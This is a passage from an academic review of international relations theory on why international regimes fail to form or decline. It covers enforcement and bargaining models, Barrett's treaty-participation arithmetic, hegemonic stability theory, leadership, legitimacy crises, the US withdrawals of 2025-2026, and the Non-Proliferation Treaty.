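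A coin toss, or a court that awards everything to one side, could avoid both outcomes, but only if the loser accepts the result. In Urpelainen's reading, Eritrea and Yemen made it harder for the loser to back out by taking their dispute over the Hanish Islands to a public arbitration tribunal in the late 1990s. Fearon's second stage, enforcement, therefore still matters when states have a fair way to choose between deals.

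Adding more states changes the bargaining again, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a separate arrangement. Like a higher discount rate, this threat makes holding out less attractive, except for a state whose membership the others cannot do without.

### Talks that never start

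If neither deal would survive the second stage, the states have nothing to bargain for. They may hold no talks, discuss only how to make monitoring possible, or sign a vague agreement for appearances. This creates a selection effect, which matters as much to the study of failed regimes as the result about patience does.

Suppose that states could gain from 100 agreements but that cheating would ruin 60 of them, so states negotiate seriously over only the other 40. They fail to agree on terms in 15 of those. The risk of cheating has then prevented four times as many agreements as haggling has. A researcher who studies only the 40 negotiations will find just the 15 failures caused by haggling, and may conclude that cheating hardly matters.

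The studies that Fearon reviews show the pattern that this effect would produce. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of broken promises had held up the talks at the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Rounds of trade negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade have regularly stalled over who should concede. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. This evidence shows that haggling is a real obstacle, but it can't show that haggling matters more than cheating, because the cases that would support the cheating explanation never reached negotiation.

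Fearon suggests following an issue over time, including the years without serious talks. Researchers should also check whether leaders believed they were losing something valuable because agreements could not be enforced. If so, researchers should find that those leaders looked hard for better ways to monitor each other.

### Arms control before and after satellites

He briefly applied this approach to American and Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had already failed. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that no disarmament agreement could be enforced without inspection. The Soviet refusal was also partly an enforcement problem, because Soviet leaders, including Nikita Khrushchev, did not believe American promises that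 inspectors would not spy.

The two governments made more progress once they could check compliance from a distance. They had argued for six years over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, largely about how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests and covered those in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites then let each side count missile sites without entering the other country. In the talks that led to the first strategic arms agreements in 1972, they argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. This is roughly what the model predicts, since better monitoring makes enforcement less of a problem and leaves bargaining as the visible obstacle.

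Fearon nevertheless thinks bargaining was the larger obstacle in the 1950s as well. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection mainly because it would relieve public pressure for disarmament. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that American military potential was bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". This is the reasoning of a state in a war of attrition, which endures the strain of waiting because it expects the other side to tire first.

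Matthew Evangelista, the historian on whom Fearon relies most for these talks, reads them as Deadlock, with most American officials preferring the arms race to any agreement within reach. The two readings are hard to tell apart because Washington rejects the available offers in both. They differ over whether American leaders saw the race as costly and would have liked to end it on better terms. Dulles's memo suggests that he did. Evangelista accepts this for Eisenhower and Dulles but not for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who he thinks could block concessions. One memo and a short survey of the secondary literature can't settle the matter, and Fearon presents the case as a preliminary assessment. The case still counts against the idea that inspection alone would have ended the arms race in 1955.

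### A laboratory test of a long shadow

Fearon's most surprising claim is that patience can block agreement. This is hard to test on governments because nobody can reliably measure how much they discount the future. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set how much future payoffs count. Tingley did this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with 72 students who played for money.

He tested an older model that Fearon published in 1995 to explain preventive war. In that model, a state that is growing stronger relative to its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

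In the experiment, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B accepted, they divided it and, if the game went on, bargained over a new prize in the next round. If B refused, each paid 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and in all later ones. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 per cent from the second round on. The chance that each round would lead to another was 30 per cent for half of the students and 70 per cent for the rest. In theory, B should accept a first offer of 0.73 when that chance is 30 per cent and refuse every first offer when it is 70 per cent.

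The students played the whole game twice, and the predicted difference appeared the second time.

| First-round offers that B refused | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, even the second-time gap is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), though it is much clearer for generous offers, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. The students' behavior was still far from the exact predictions. With a long future, B should never have accepted a first offer but did so more than a third of the time, and with a short future, A usually offered too little.

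The experiment supports the broad claim that a longer future can make agreement less likely, but it does not test the 1998 haggling model. A refusal ended the bargaining, so nobody could hold out for a better offer. The players also had no agreement to enforce afterwards. Tingley varied the chance of another round rather than the players' patience. Theorists often treat the two as equivalent, but people may respond to them differently.

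### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, dispute the assumption in the models so far that a state breaks a rule because it expects to gain. They argue that states tend to keep their treaties and that most breaches are not deliberate, a view known as the managerial school. A treaty may be so unclear that governments honestly disagree about what it requires. A poor state may promise to report its emissions every year but lack the staff to measure them. Economic or social conditions may change faster than a government can adjust.

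Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons to expect compliance. Officials have limited time and do not constantly reconsider whether to comply with every treaty. Bureaucracies follow rules, and once a treaty is one of them, anyone who proposes to break it has to persuade colleagues who would normally follow it. Governments also shape the terms before they sign. The State Department had to clear the American position on the ozone convention of 1985 with many agencies, so the position already reflected many of the interests that might later have resisted it.

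If this is right, penalties are usually the wrong remedy. They are expensive and hard to organise, their effect is doubtful, and they cannot make a state do what it is unable to do. Clearer rules, technical help, money and patient discussion should work better. A regime can also succeed without perfect obedience, as long as states obey enough to protect the interests they created it for.

The evidence for a general tendency to comply is weak, as Chayes and Chayes concede. They ask how one would score Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for decades but invaded Iran and Kuwait. They treat the tendency as a working assumption, and say the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also an assumption. Their explanations of particular breaches are easier to test, but the evidence does not always support them. The Gothenburg Protocol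 of 1999, which limits air pollution, is clearly worded and gave its parties adequate time to adjust, and parties with greater political capacity did not comply better.

Critics from the enforcement school also suspect that states comply mainly because they promise so little. The two schools also have different expectations about a single breach. A state that lacks the means to comply should improve its record when it gets money or trained staff, while a state that is cheating for gain should improve when others detect breaches sooner and respond. Chayes and Chayes are probably right that analysts too often assume cheating, but a government that is cheating has an incentive to claim that it lacks the means to comply.

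### Why states stay outside

Both schools are mainly concerned with states that have signed. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that they miss the harder problem of getting states to join. Under international law, a state is expected to keep its treaties, but no rule obliges it to join one, so it can often enjoy the benefits of a treaty without joining.

Suppose 100 identical states are deciding whether to cut pollution. A cut costs the state that makes it 10 and brings every state, including that one, a benefit of 1. If *k* states cut pollution, each of them gets *k* − 10, and each of the others gets *k*. If all 100 do, each gets 90. But whatever the others do, a state saves 10 and loses only 1 by not cutting.

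A treaty among all 100 states cannot hold. If one member stops contributing, the other 99 still get 89 each. They could hurt the defector enough only if many of them stopped too, and if all did, each would fall from 89 to 0. They would do better to overlook the defection, and because every state can see this in advance, the threat of punishment deters nobody.

A treaty among ten can hold. Its members just break even, since 10 − 10 = 0. If one leaves, the remaining nine would get −1 each by carrying on, so they stop, and the state that left gains nothing. An eleventh state has no reason to join, because it gets 10 outside and would get only 1 inside. So ten states contribute, and the world gains 900 of a possible 9,000, all of which goes to the 90 states outside. (The result does not hang on the tie. If a cut cost 9.5, ten members would gain 0.5 each, and nine would still lose by carrying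 on.)

In this example, the number of members is the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to a single state, rounded up. If a cut cost 99.5, all 100 states would join, because the treaty would not be worth keeping if even one left. But each would gain only 0.5, or 50 in total, so full cooperation is easiest to sustain when states gain least from it.

Much of the later literature reaches a similar conclusion. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) summarises it as a paradox of cooperation, in which a stable treaty has few members or brings little improvement. The field traces this paradox to a 1994 article by Barrett. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, no more than three states sign in the basic model that grew out of that article, although trade between the states can make the stable group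 much larger.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Real states differ in size and in what they stand to lose, and a few large ones may account for most of a problem. Barrett also requires that the states left to punish a defector not prefer to renegotiate. Without that condition, a treaty of 100 patient states could survive if each believed that its own departure would end the agreement. He adds the condition because the other 99 seem to have little reason to end it.

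Barrett's result in the example holds even if every state keeps its word. Members can do no worse to a state that cheats than treat it as if it had left. If that threat is enough to keep states from leaving, it is also enough to keep them from cheating. If it isn't, only a few states will sign, and a habit of compliance will help only among them. So Barrett can accept Chayes and Chayes's claim that states keep their promises and still expect, as the enforcement school does, far too little cooperation.

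Penalizing states that stay out can help. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restrict trade with non-members in the substances it controls, and by 1998 nearly every country had joined. In the example above, a trade loss of more than 9 for each outsider would make every state want to join, if members were willing to impose it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had no trade restrictions against non-members, as Barrett pointed out soon after it was negotiated. The United States later declined to ratify it.

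### Officials who fear breaking a promise

States may also stay out because they doubt they could comply. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested this on 95 American policy professionals, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. The participants had an average of 22 years of relevant experience.

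Each participant read one of two randomly assigned versions of an imaginary trade agreement and estimated how likely they would be to sign it. In one version, an independent body would promptly take benefits away from any country that broke the rules. The other had no formal means of punishment. The researchers then told everyone there was a 50 per cent chance the United States would be unable to comply, and asked again.

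After the warning, the share of participants who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from 64 to 37 per cent. On average, participants lowered their estimated chance of signing by about 15 percentage points. The drop was only 3 points larger when the treaty included formal punishment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So these officials were reluctant to make promises that their country might break, even when no formal penalty would follow.

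This fits the managerial view that officials take treaty obligations seriously, but it also fits an enforcement view if they were worried about informal retaliation or a damaged reputation. Another result suggests such long-term worries. The researchers measured patience by offering participants 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. The more patient participants cut their willingness to sign by about 11 points more than the less patient ones. This is a third effect of patience, in addition to the two in Fearon's model. It makes people warier of signing a treaty they may not be able to keep. But the researchers did not assign patience at random, so something else about patient people could explain the difference.

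The finding about formal punishment is also less firm than it looks. The study had only 95 participants, so its results are compatible with an extra drop of roughly 12 points when the treaty has penalties. The researchers reminded both groups that a breach could damage American credibility, which may have left less for a formal penalty to add. They also asked only about the risk that one's own country would default, but a government has to consider whether others will cheat too. In earlier work, the same team found that an enforcement mechanism made such professionals more willing to sign. The results give negotiators some reason to doubt that penalties will scare states away, at least for American officials and trade agreements.

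## The view that regimes need a leader

Inspections, penalties and side payments might save many agreements, but someone has to pay for them, and every state would rather someone else did. Some analysts think this is the main reason regimes fail. In their view, states cooperate when one of them is strong enough and willing to pay, and stop when that state weakens or withdraws.

The idea goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who wanted to explain why the depression of the 1930s was so deep and so long. He concluded in 1973 that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

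### Why nobody stopped the depression

In a slump, Kindleberger's stabiliser has to do things that look foolish for a country acting alone. It keeps its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, continues lending abroad when other lenders pull out, and supplies cash to foreign banks during a panic. Kindleberger later added keeping exchange rates steady and coordinating economic policies to the list. These services are public goods, because no country can be shut out of a calmer world economy and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each country can therefore wait for another to provide them.

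In Kindleberger's account, Britain did most of the work of leading the world economy before 1914. By 1931 it no longer had the means to do so. When Austria's largest bank collapsed that May, the Bank of England made an emergency loan to the Austrian central bank but could not afford a large rescue. By September the panic had reached London, and Britain abandoned the gold standard.

The United States had the means to lead but would not use them. American lending to Europe had been shrinking since 1928. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, just as other countries needed markets for their exports. In July 1933, President Roosevelt rejected a currency stabilization plan under discussion at a conference in London, and the conference soon broke up.

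The history supports Kindleberger's claim that no state led. It is weaker evidence that only a single state could have led, since Britain, France and the United States never seriously tried to do so together. Kindleberger thought joint attempts were unlikely to work, and in 1981 he worried less about one power dominating than about too many free riders "waiting for a storekeeper to appear".

### Two kinds of hegemon

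Other scholars extended the argument from financial crises to regimes in general. According to their hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon, a state strong enough to supply or impose cooperation largely by itself, creates and maintains regimes, which weaken as power becomes more equal. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, point out that Kindleberger would probably not endorse this extension. They also resolve an apparent contradiction by explaining that, under the theory, many states can obey a common rule, such as a tariff limit, but will not share the burden of making and enforcing it.

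The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a group is most likely to get a public good if one member gains enough to pay for it alone. Suppose an emergency loan fund costs 60 a year and brings the world benefits of 100, which countries receive in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 65 per cent of the world economy will pay the full 60 because it receives 65 in benefits. The other countries share the remaining 35 and pay nothing.

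This is the benevolent version of the theory, though the hegemon acts from self-interest. In the coercive version, the hegemon makes the others contribute. It could charge them up to 35 for the fund. At 35, the hegemon's gain would rise from 5 to 40, and the others would be no better off than without the fund. Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), insists on separating the two versions because their implications differ. Small states should welcome a benevolent hegemon and regret its decline, but they may be glad when a coercive one declines.

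Power can also settle the terms of a deal. Krasner argues that strong states decide who takes part in negotiations and who moves first, and use threats or rewards to change what the others want. The United States used this kind of coercion when it tried to stop its Cold War allies from selling technology to the Soviet Union.

The evidence poses problems for both versions. Scholars generalised from only two hegemons, nineteenth-century Britain and the United States after 1945. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) already cited scholars who doubted whether Britain had been one. Hasenclever and colleagues review studies of East–West relations and of the Arctic, which found several regimes that formed without a hegemon.

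The theory also applies to fewer problems than its early supporters thought. The political scientist John Conybeare objected that free trade is not a public good, because a country can put tariffs on one partner's goods and spare another's. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, reply that shutting a country out takes political effort and costly monitoring, so open trade comes close to being a public good in practice. Their reply defends part of the theory, but a regime that can easily exclude countries that don't contribute has much less need of a hegemon.

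### When a few states can replace one

Snidal's main objection is that the theory assumes its conclusion. It assumes that states cannot act together, which implies that only a single state can supply a public good. But a few large states may be able to act together. The test is what theorists call *k*, the smallest number of states that would gain by supplying the good even if nobody else contributed.

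In the loan fund example, *k* is 1 while country A has 65 per cent of the world economy. Now suppose B and C catch up.

| Country | Share before | Net gain before | Share after | Pays after | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 5 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 22 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| All others | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

No country would now pay 60 alone, and no two would either, since A and B together receive only 58. All three together receive 80, so *k* is 3. If they split the cost in proportion to their shares, each receives more than it pays. Each knows that the fund will close if it stops paying, because the other two could not cover the cost without a loss. B could free-ride safely while A was dominant but no longer can, so A's decline has given B a reason to contribute.

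The outcome can even improve. Suppose a better fund would cost another 60 and bring another 80 in benefits. The old hegemon would have received only 52 of those benefits, so it would have refused to pay. The three countries together would receive 64, so they gain by paying for it. Snidal used formal models to reach the same general conclusion, that a hegemon's decline may leave states collectively better off, with the benefits shared more fairly.

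In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) call his defence of that conclusion ill-founded but reach the same conclusion with a different model. They add that the hegemon may gain from its own decline, as A does here, because it no longer pays for everyone.

The condition is demanding, though. If the world economy consisted of 100 equal countries, *k* would be 61, and 61 governments are harder to organise than three. Barrett's treaty of ten states out of 100 rests on the same arithmetic. His result was discouraging because ten small polluters make little difference, whereas three countries with most of the world's economy can supply most of what a regime needs.

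A coalition can also fail because too many states can join it. If a fourth large country appears and any three of the four can pay for the regime, each will hope that the other three do. Hausken and Plümper find this problem in their model of joint leadership, where several sets of leaders are stable and each country prefers a different one.

Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, describes an extreme case in which several people on a dock see someone drowning. Any of them could attempt the rescue, but each would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose the benefit of a rescue is twice the burden on the rescuer, and each bystander acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody jumps in is then 25 per cent with two bystanders and about 46 per cent with ten. Snidal's criticism therefore only partly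 answers Kindleberger's worry about a world of free riders, since several capable states may do less than one would.

### Regimes that outlive their builders

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane accepts that cooperation is hard to organise and that a hegemon often helps to create a regime. But he rejects the fatalism that hegemonic stability theory can encourage, arguing that a regime may survive the hegemon's decline because states would find it so hard to build another.

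Suppose a regime costs 100 to set up and 5 a year to run, and brings its members 10 a year. States that look fifteen years ahead would not build it, because they would gain 75 after running costs, less than the 100 needed to set it up. If a hegemon has already built it, they gain 5 a year by keeping it. An existing regime also gives governments a place to meet and a set of rules to start from, which makes it easier to assemble a coalition like Snidal's.

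The trade and monetary talks of the later twentieth century continued after American economic dominance had faded, much as Keohane would expect. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* treats the great powers that cooperate within such an arrangement as a "group hegemon". On this view, the powers need an institution as well as shared power, because the institution helps them trust one another and keep their bargains.

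Keohane's argument covers the cost of building a regime better than the cost of running it. Suppose the regime in the example instead costs 15 a year to run, and the hegemon has been paying 10 of that. The other members have been paying the remaining 5 and receiving benefits worth 10. Once the hegemon leaves, they would have to pay all 15 for the same benefits, so they would do better to let the regime close.

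### Leadership as a skill

Getting fifty governments to sign a text takes leadership as well as power. Young distinguishes three kinds of leadership, all exercised by individuals. Structural leaders turn a state's resources into bargaining leverage, for instance by offering aid or threatening to close a market. Entrepreneurial leaders find compromises and present issues in a form that others can accept, as Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN Environment Programme, did in the ozone talks of the 1980s. Intellectual leaders change how negotiators understand the problem, as John Maynard Keynes did for the monetary system before the Bretton Woods conference of 1944.

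Young expects talks to fail unless at least two of the three kinds of leadership are present. A hegemon's diplomats can supply structural leadership but may lack the other two kinds, which a small country or an official with no army can supply. Underdal similarly counts the skill and energy of informal leaders separately from the distribution of power.

Young and Gail Osherenko tested this and other hypotheses on six Arctic cases. Hasenclever and colleagues report contrary evidence for only two of the hypotheses, in one case each. The result is encouraging but weak, because states had failed to create a regime in only one of the six cases, Arctic haze. With so few failures, a study can't show that leadership was missing where talks failed. Leadership is also easy to see in hindsight, since people tend to credit whoever was chairing the talks when a deal was reached.

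### Does it help when the strong want action?

Concentrated power helps a regime only if the states that hold it want the regime to work. The two environmental datasets described earlier allow a rough test, because their coders recorded whether power favoured pushers or laggards. The first results differ in sign. Pushers' power has an average partial correlation of 0.40 with behavioural change and 0.21 with problem-solving in the Oslo-Seattle cases, but −0.17 with compliance and −0.15 with problem change in the International Regimes Database.

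Part of the gap may come from coding. When coders disagreed about power in regimes that appear in both datasets, the International Regimes Database coders gave pushers the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time. This could weaken a positive correlation but probably would not make it negative. Breitmeier and colleagues made more progress by splitting the second dataset by how much the parties' interests conflicted.

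| Correlation of pushers' power with the regime's contribution to | Interests conflict most | Interests largely converge |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Problem change | 0.09 | −0.51 |

Strong pushers are associated with better compliance where interests clash, but their power makes little difference where interests converge, because nobody then needs much pushing. This fits Underdal's earlier finding, from the Oslo-Seattle cases, that leadership matters most on malign problems.

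The correlation of 0.53 is weaker support than it looks. Breitmeier and colleagues mark only the −0.51 as statistically significant. A correlation of 0.53 would usually pass the standard test with about fifteen cases or more, so this one probably rests on fewer. The pattern also reverses when they measure malignity by incentives to defect. Even on the most contested problems, pushers' power has almost no relation to whether the regime helped to solve them, perhaps because strong states can make others obey rules that are too weak to work.

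The −0.51 is harder to explain. Perhaps powerful states that all want a problem solved will act with or without a regime, so the regime gets little credit. Breitmeier and colleagues don't test this.

Leadership's role is clearer when factors are examined together. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) finds which combinations of conditions go together with an outcome. Breitmeier and colleagues applied it to the malign problems in the Oslo-Seattle data. Every combination they linked to high problem-solving included a power advantage for pushers, good knowledge of the problem, and either majority voting or a capable institution. These combinations rest on about twenty cases, and some rest on only two or three.

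Earlier work by Underdal suggests why voting rules also matter. Replacing consensus with majority voting seems to help mainly where pushers are strong, since states that cannot assemble a majority gain little from it. A regime with strong pushers can therefore still stall if its rules let one laggard block everything.

Young concludes from the wider literature that a regime can succeed without a hegemon, but that a coalition of influential states that starts the regime and pushes again at critical moments seems important. During the Cold War, for example, leading states on both sides joined to create the regime for Antarctica. Young also advises leaders to recruit as many members as possible, not just enough to win a vote, because states left outside can free-ride and members have to carry out the rules at home.

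### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both exits took effect in January 2026. In a memorandum that month, he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The administration also gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of December 2026.

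These exits test Kindleberger's argument better than they test the claim that regimes fade as a hegemon declines. The United States was still the richest and best-armed country in the world. As in the 1930s, it was able to lead but unwilling. The theories differ on what should happen next.

| Theory | What it implies after an American exit |
|---|---|
| Benevolent hegemony | Nobody replaces the money, and services shrink or stop. |
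| Coercive hegemony | Members stop paying and complying once nobody makes them, unless they wanted the regime anyway. |
| Snidal's small group | A few large states take over if together they gain more than the cost. |
| Keohane's durable regimes | Members keep the existing body, even if they would not have built it today. |
| Young's leading coalition | The body survives, but makes progress only where a group of states pushes. |

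The WHO lost its largest donor, the United States, which had given it about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, or roughly $640 million a year. In May 2025 the remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. China promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. So others filled part of the gap and the organisation shrank, much as the benevolent version implies.

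But that same month the members also adopted a new agreement on preparing for pandemics without the United States. Keohane and Young can both cite this as evidence, since an existing forum and a group of determined states were enough to finish the text. The members finished it partly by postponing one of the hardest questions, which was how countries should share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

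The climate convention's secretariat was much cheaper to rescue. The United States had been responsible for about a fifth of its core budget, and the charity of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg offered to cover the gap. In June 2025 governments agreed to raise the secretariat's budget by 10 per cent, to €81.5 million for two years, with China's share rising from 15 to 20 per cent. In Snidal's terms, *k* is small when the bill is small, and a single donor may be enough. But keeping a secretariat open is a modest achievement. At the climate summit in Brazil that November, to which the United States sent no official delegation, governments could not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The American absence can't be the whole reason, because oil-producing states opposed the plan.

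UNESCO is the best example in support of Keohane's view. The United States had already left twice, from 1984 to 2003 and from 2018 to 2023, and UNESCO survived both times. By 2025 the United States contributed only about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget.

These bodies have had little time to adjust, and the United States cut foreign aid over the same period, so the effect of leaving is hard to isolate. So far, most regimes seem able to survive without American money, though expensive services suffer. They may have more trouble with American opposition. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, which remained a member, then threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. In October, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a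 year.

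## The view that regimes fail when they lose legitimacy

Threats like those the United States made against the shipping plan can change votes, but few states are strong enough to make them, and carrying them out is costly, as are side payments. States may also follow a rule because they think the body that made it had the right to do so. Regimes have little force or money of their own, so some scholars think regimes depend heavily on this belief and decline when members lose it. Young considers fairness and legitimacy especially important where members have to keep participating, because it is hard to hold a government to a rule year after year if it thinks the rule is unfair.

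### Belief and justified authority

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. It can have one without the other. Members may trust a trade body because they don't know that a few rich countries write its rules in private, and they may resent a court that treats them fairly but keeps ruling against them.

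Anyone who blames a regime's collapse on unfair rules has to show that members thought the rules were unfair and acted on that belief, because unfairness that nobody notices does not change anyone's behaviour.

The legal scholar Thomas Franck tried to explain why governments usually obey international rules that hardly anyone enforces. In his view, they feel a pull towards compliance when they believe that a rule came about and is applied through the right process. He argued that this pull is stronger when the rule's text makes clear what it requires, when ceremony or a long history marks the rule as authoritative, when it treats like cases alike or bases any exception on a principle, and when it rests on accepted rules about how states make law. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is clear, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere plainly breaks it. A promise to negotiate in good faith is much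 less clear, because a government can talk for decades and still claim to comply.

Chayes and Chayes also blame many breaches on unclear rules. But if states comply better with clear rules, that doesn't prove they comply because they believe the rules are legitimate. Clear rules make cheating easier to spot, so even a government that worried only about getting caught would comply better with them.

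Franck mainly explains why states accept rules, whereas Buchanan and Keohane ask when an institution deserves acceptance. They don't think the consent of states is enough, because weak states may have no real choice. At the end of the Uruguay Round, for example, the United States and the European Community left the old trade treaty and joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO). A poor country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. But Buchanan and Keohane think it unrealistic to expect a global body to be as democratic as a good national government.

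Their own standard lies in between. Democratic governments must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must bring benefits that no feasible alternative would, and its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and stated goals. Outsiders must also be able to get enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge it. A regime captured by a narrow group could fail this test long before its members lost faith in it.

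### From complaint to decline

In the usual account, a regime begins to fail when members come to see its procedures or results as unfair and stop believing that it has the right to make demands on them. Governments then contribute less money, refuse to give the regime new tasks and take its rules less seriously. Eventually some leave or set up a rival. The regime achieves less as a result, which gives members more reason to doubt it.

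Members can also respond to a crisis by repairing the regime. The Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 ended in bitter complaints, partly because a small group of leaders had drafted its main text in private. Bolivia and Ecuador objected to the carbon markets that the Kyoto Protocol had created, and American and Australian governments had complained earlier that Kyoto's limits applied only to rich countries. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné et al., 2022) argues that such complaints shaped the Paris Agreement of 2015, which covers rich and poor countries and includes approaches that don't rely on markets.

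Paris also lets each government set its own target. Sommerer and colleagues therefore describe it as both a recovery, because the members could again reach a major agreement, and a loss, because governments took back some control from the convention. They think a crisis can make officials and campaigners pay attention to an institution they had taken for granted.

### Thirty-two organisations under attack

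Sommerer and colleagues looked for both effects in 32 organisations, half of them global and half regional, from the UN to the Nordic Council. They searched international news agency reports from 1985 to 2020 for criticism of each organisation and demonstrations against it, and found more than 6,000 articles. A year counted as a crisis if it was among the worst quarter of years for that organisation and had at least three articles. This gave 109 crisis years, though about a third of the organisations had none. Criticism peaked around 2000 and rose again after 2016, but not to its earlier level.

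The researchers then checked whether an organisation's resources, formal powers or output changed sharply in the four years after a crisis. This part of the study ended in 2015. The table shows all the large changes they found, whether or not a crisis came first.

| What changed | Large falls | Large rises |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or budget | 89 | 173 |
| Formal powers (majority voting, delegated authority, range of policy areas) | 11 | 61 |
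| Number of decisions per year | 102 | 103 |

Crises in general had no clear effect on any of these. The World Bank's budget, for example, kept growing through the mass protests around 2000. Sommerer and colleagues found effects only for particular kinds of crisis or organisation. Organisations that used majority voting more were more likely to gain staff or money after a crisis. When criticism came from many kinds of people at once, organisations were more likely to lose staff or money soon afterwards, but also more likely to gain formal powers after three years. When governments led the criticism, organisations tended to make fewer decisions over the next two years. In total, 33 results pointed to stronger organisations and 29 to weaker ones.

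Chance could explain many of those 62 results. The researchers examined ten definitions of a crisis and six features of organisations that might alter its effect. They used several time lags and two definitions of a large change, and tested rises and falls separately, which makes about 700 possible results. If crises had no effect, chance would still produce about 35 results of this kind at the 10 per cent significance level given with their tables. Some of the 62 are probably real, but it is hard to know which. Chance would also tend to produce a nearly even split between good and bad effects.

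The finding that organisations make fewer decisions when governments are hostile to them is one of the more plausible, but it may have little to do with legitimacy. One of the researchers' examples is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe after 2005. Russia was attacking its election monitoring at the time and could also block its decisions, because the organisation decides by consensus. The same dispute could have caused both the criticism and the drop in decisions.

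News reports are also an imperfect measure of lost belief, since a minister may attack an organisation to win a concession or to please voters at home. The sample consists almost entirely of organisations that survived, so it would miss any that a crisis destroyed. Budgets and counts of decisions can show whether an organisation can act, but not whether states obey it. The study is therefore better evidence against the idea that public crises usually cripple organisations than against the idea that lost legitimacy can make a regime fail.

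Surveys measure belief more directly. In a companion project, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen ran parallel surveys of citizens and elites in several countries and found that elites consistently viewed global institutions more favourably. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in socioeconomic status, political values, identity and trust in institutions. Because elites decide on the budgets of international organisations, the gap may help explain how an unpopular organisation keeps its funding, at least until voters elect someone who shares their doubts.

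But these surveys were designed to explain why people believe an organisation is legitimate, not the effects of that belief. The most comprehensive international survey, the World Values Survey, covers few organisations and has several years between rounds. For most organisations, nobody can yet check whether a fall in trust came before a fall in funding or compliance.

### The bargain over nuclear weapons

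Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have complained for decades that it is unfair, so if grievance alone could ruin a regime, the effects should be visible here. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divides states into two classes. Those that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) did not have to give up their weapons at once. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

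On Franck's account, this bargain was weak from the start because it treats states differently according to a date and sets no deadline for the disarmament it promises. In 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The nuclear powers can point out that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Their critics reply that all five are modernising their weapons, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026.

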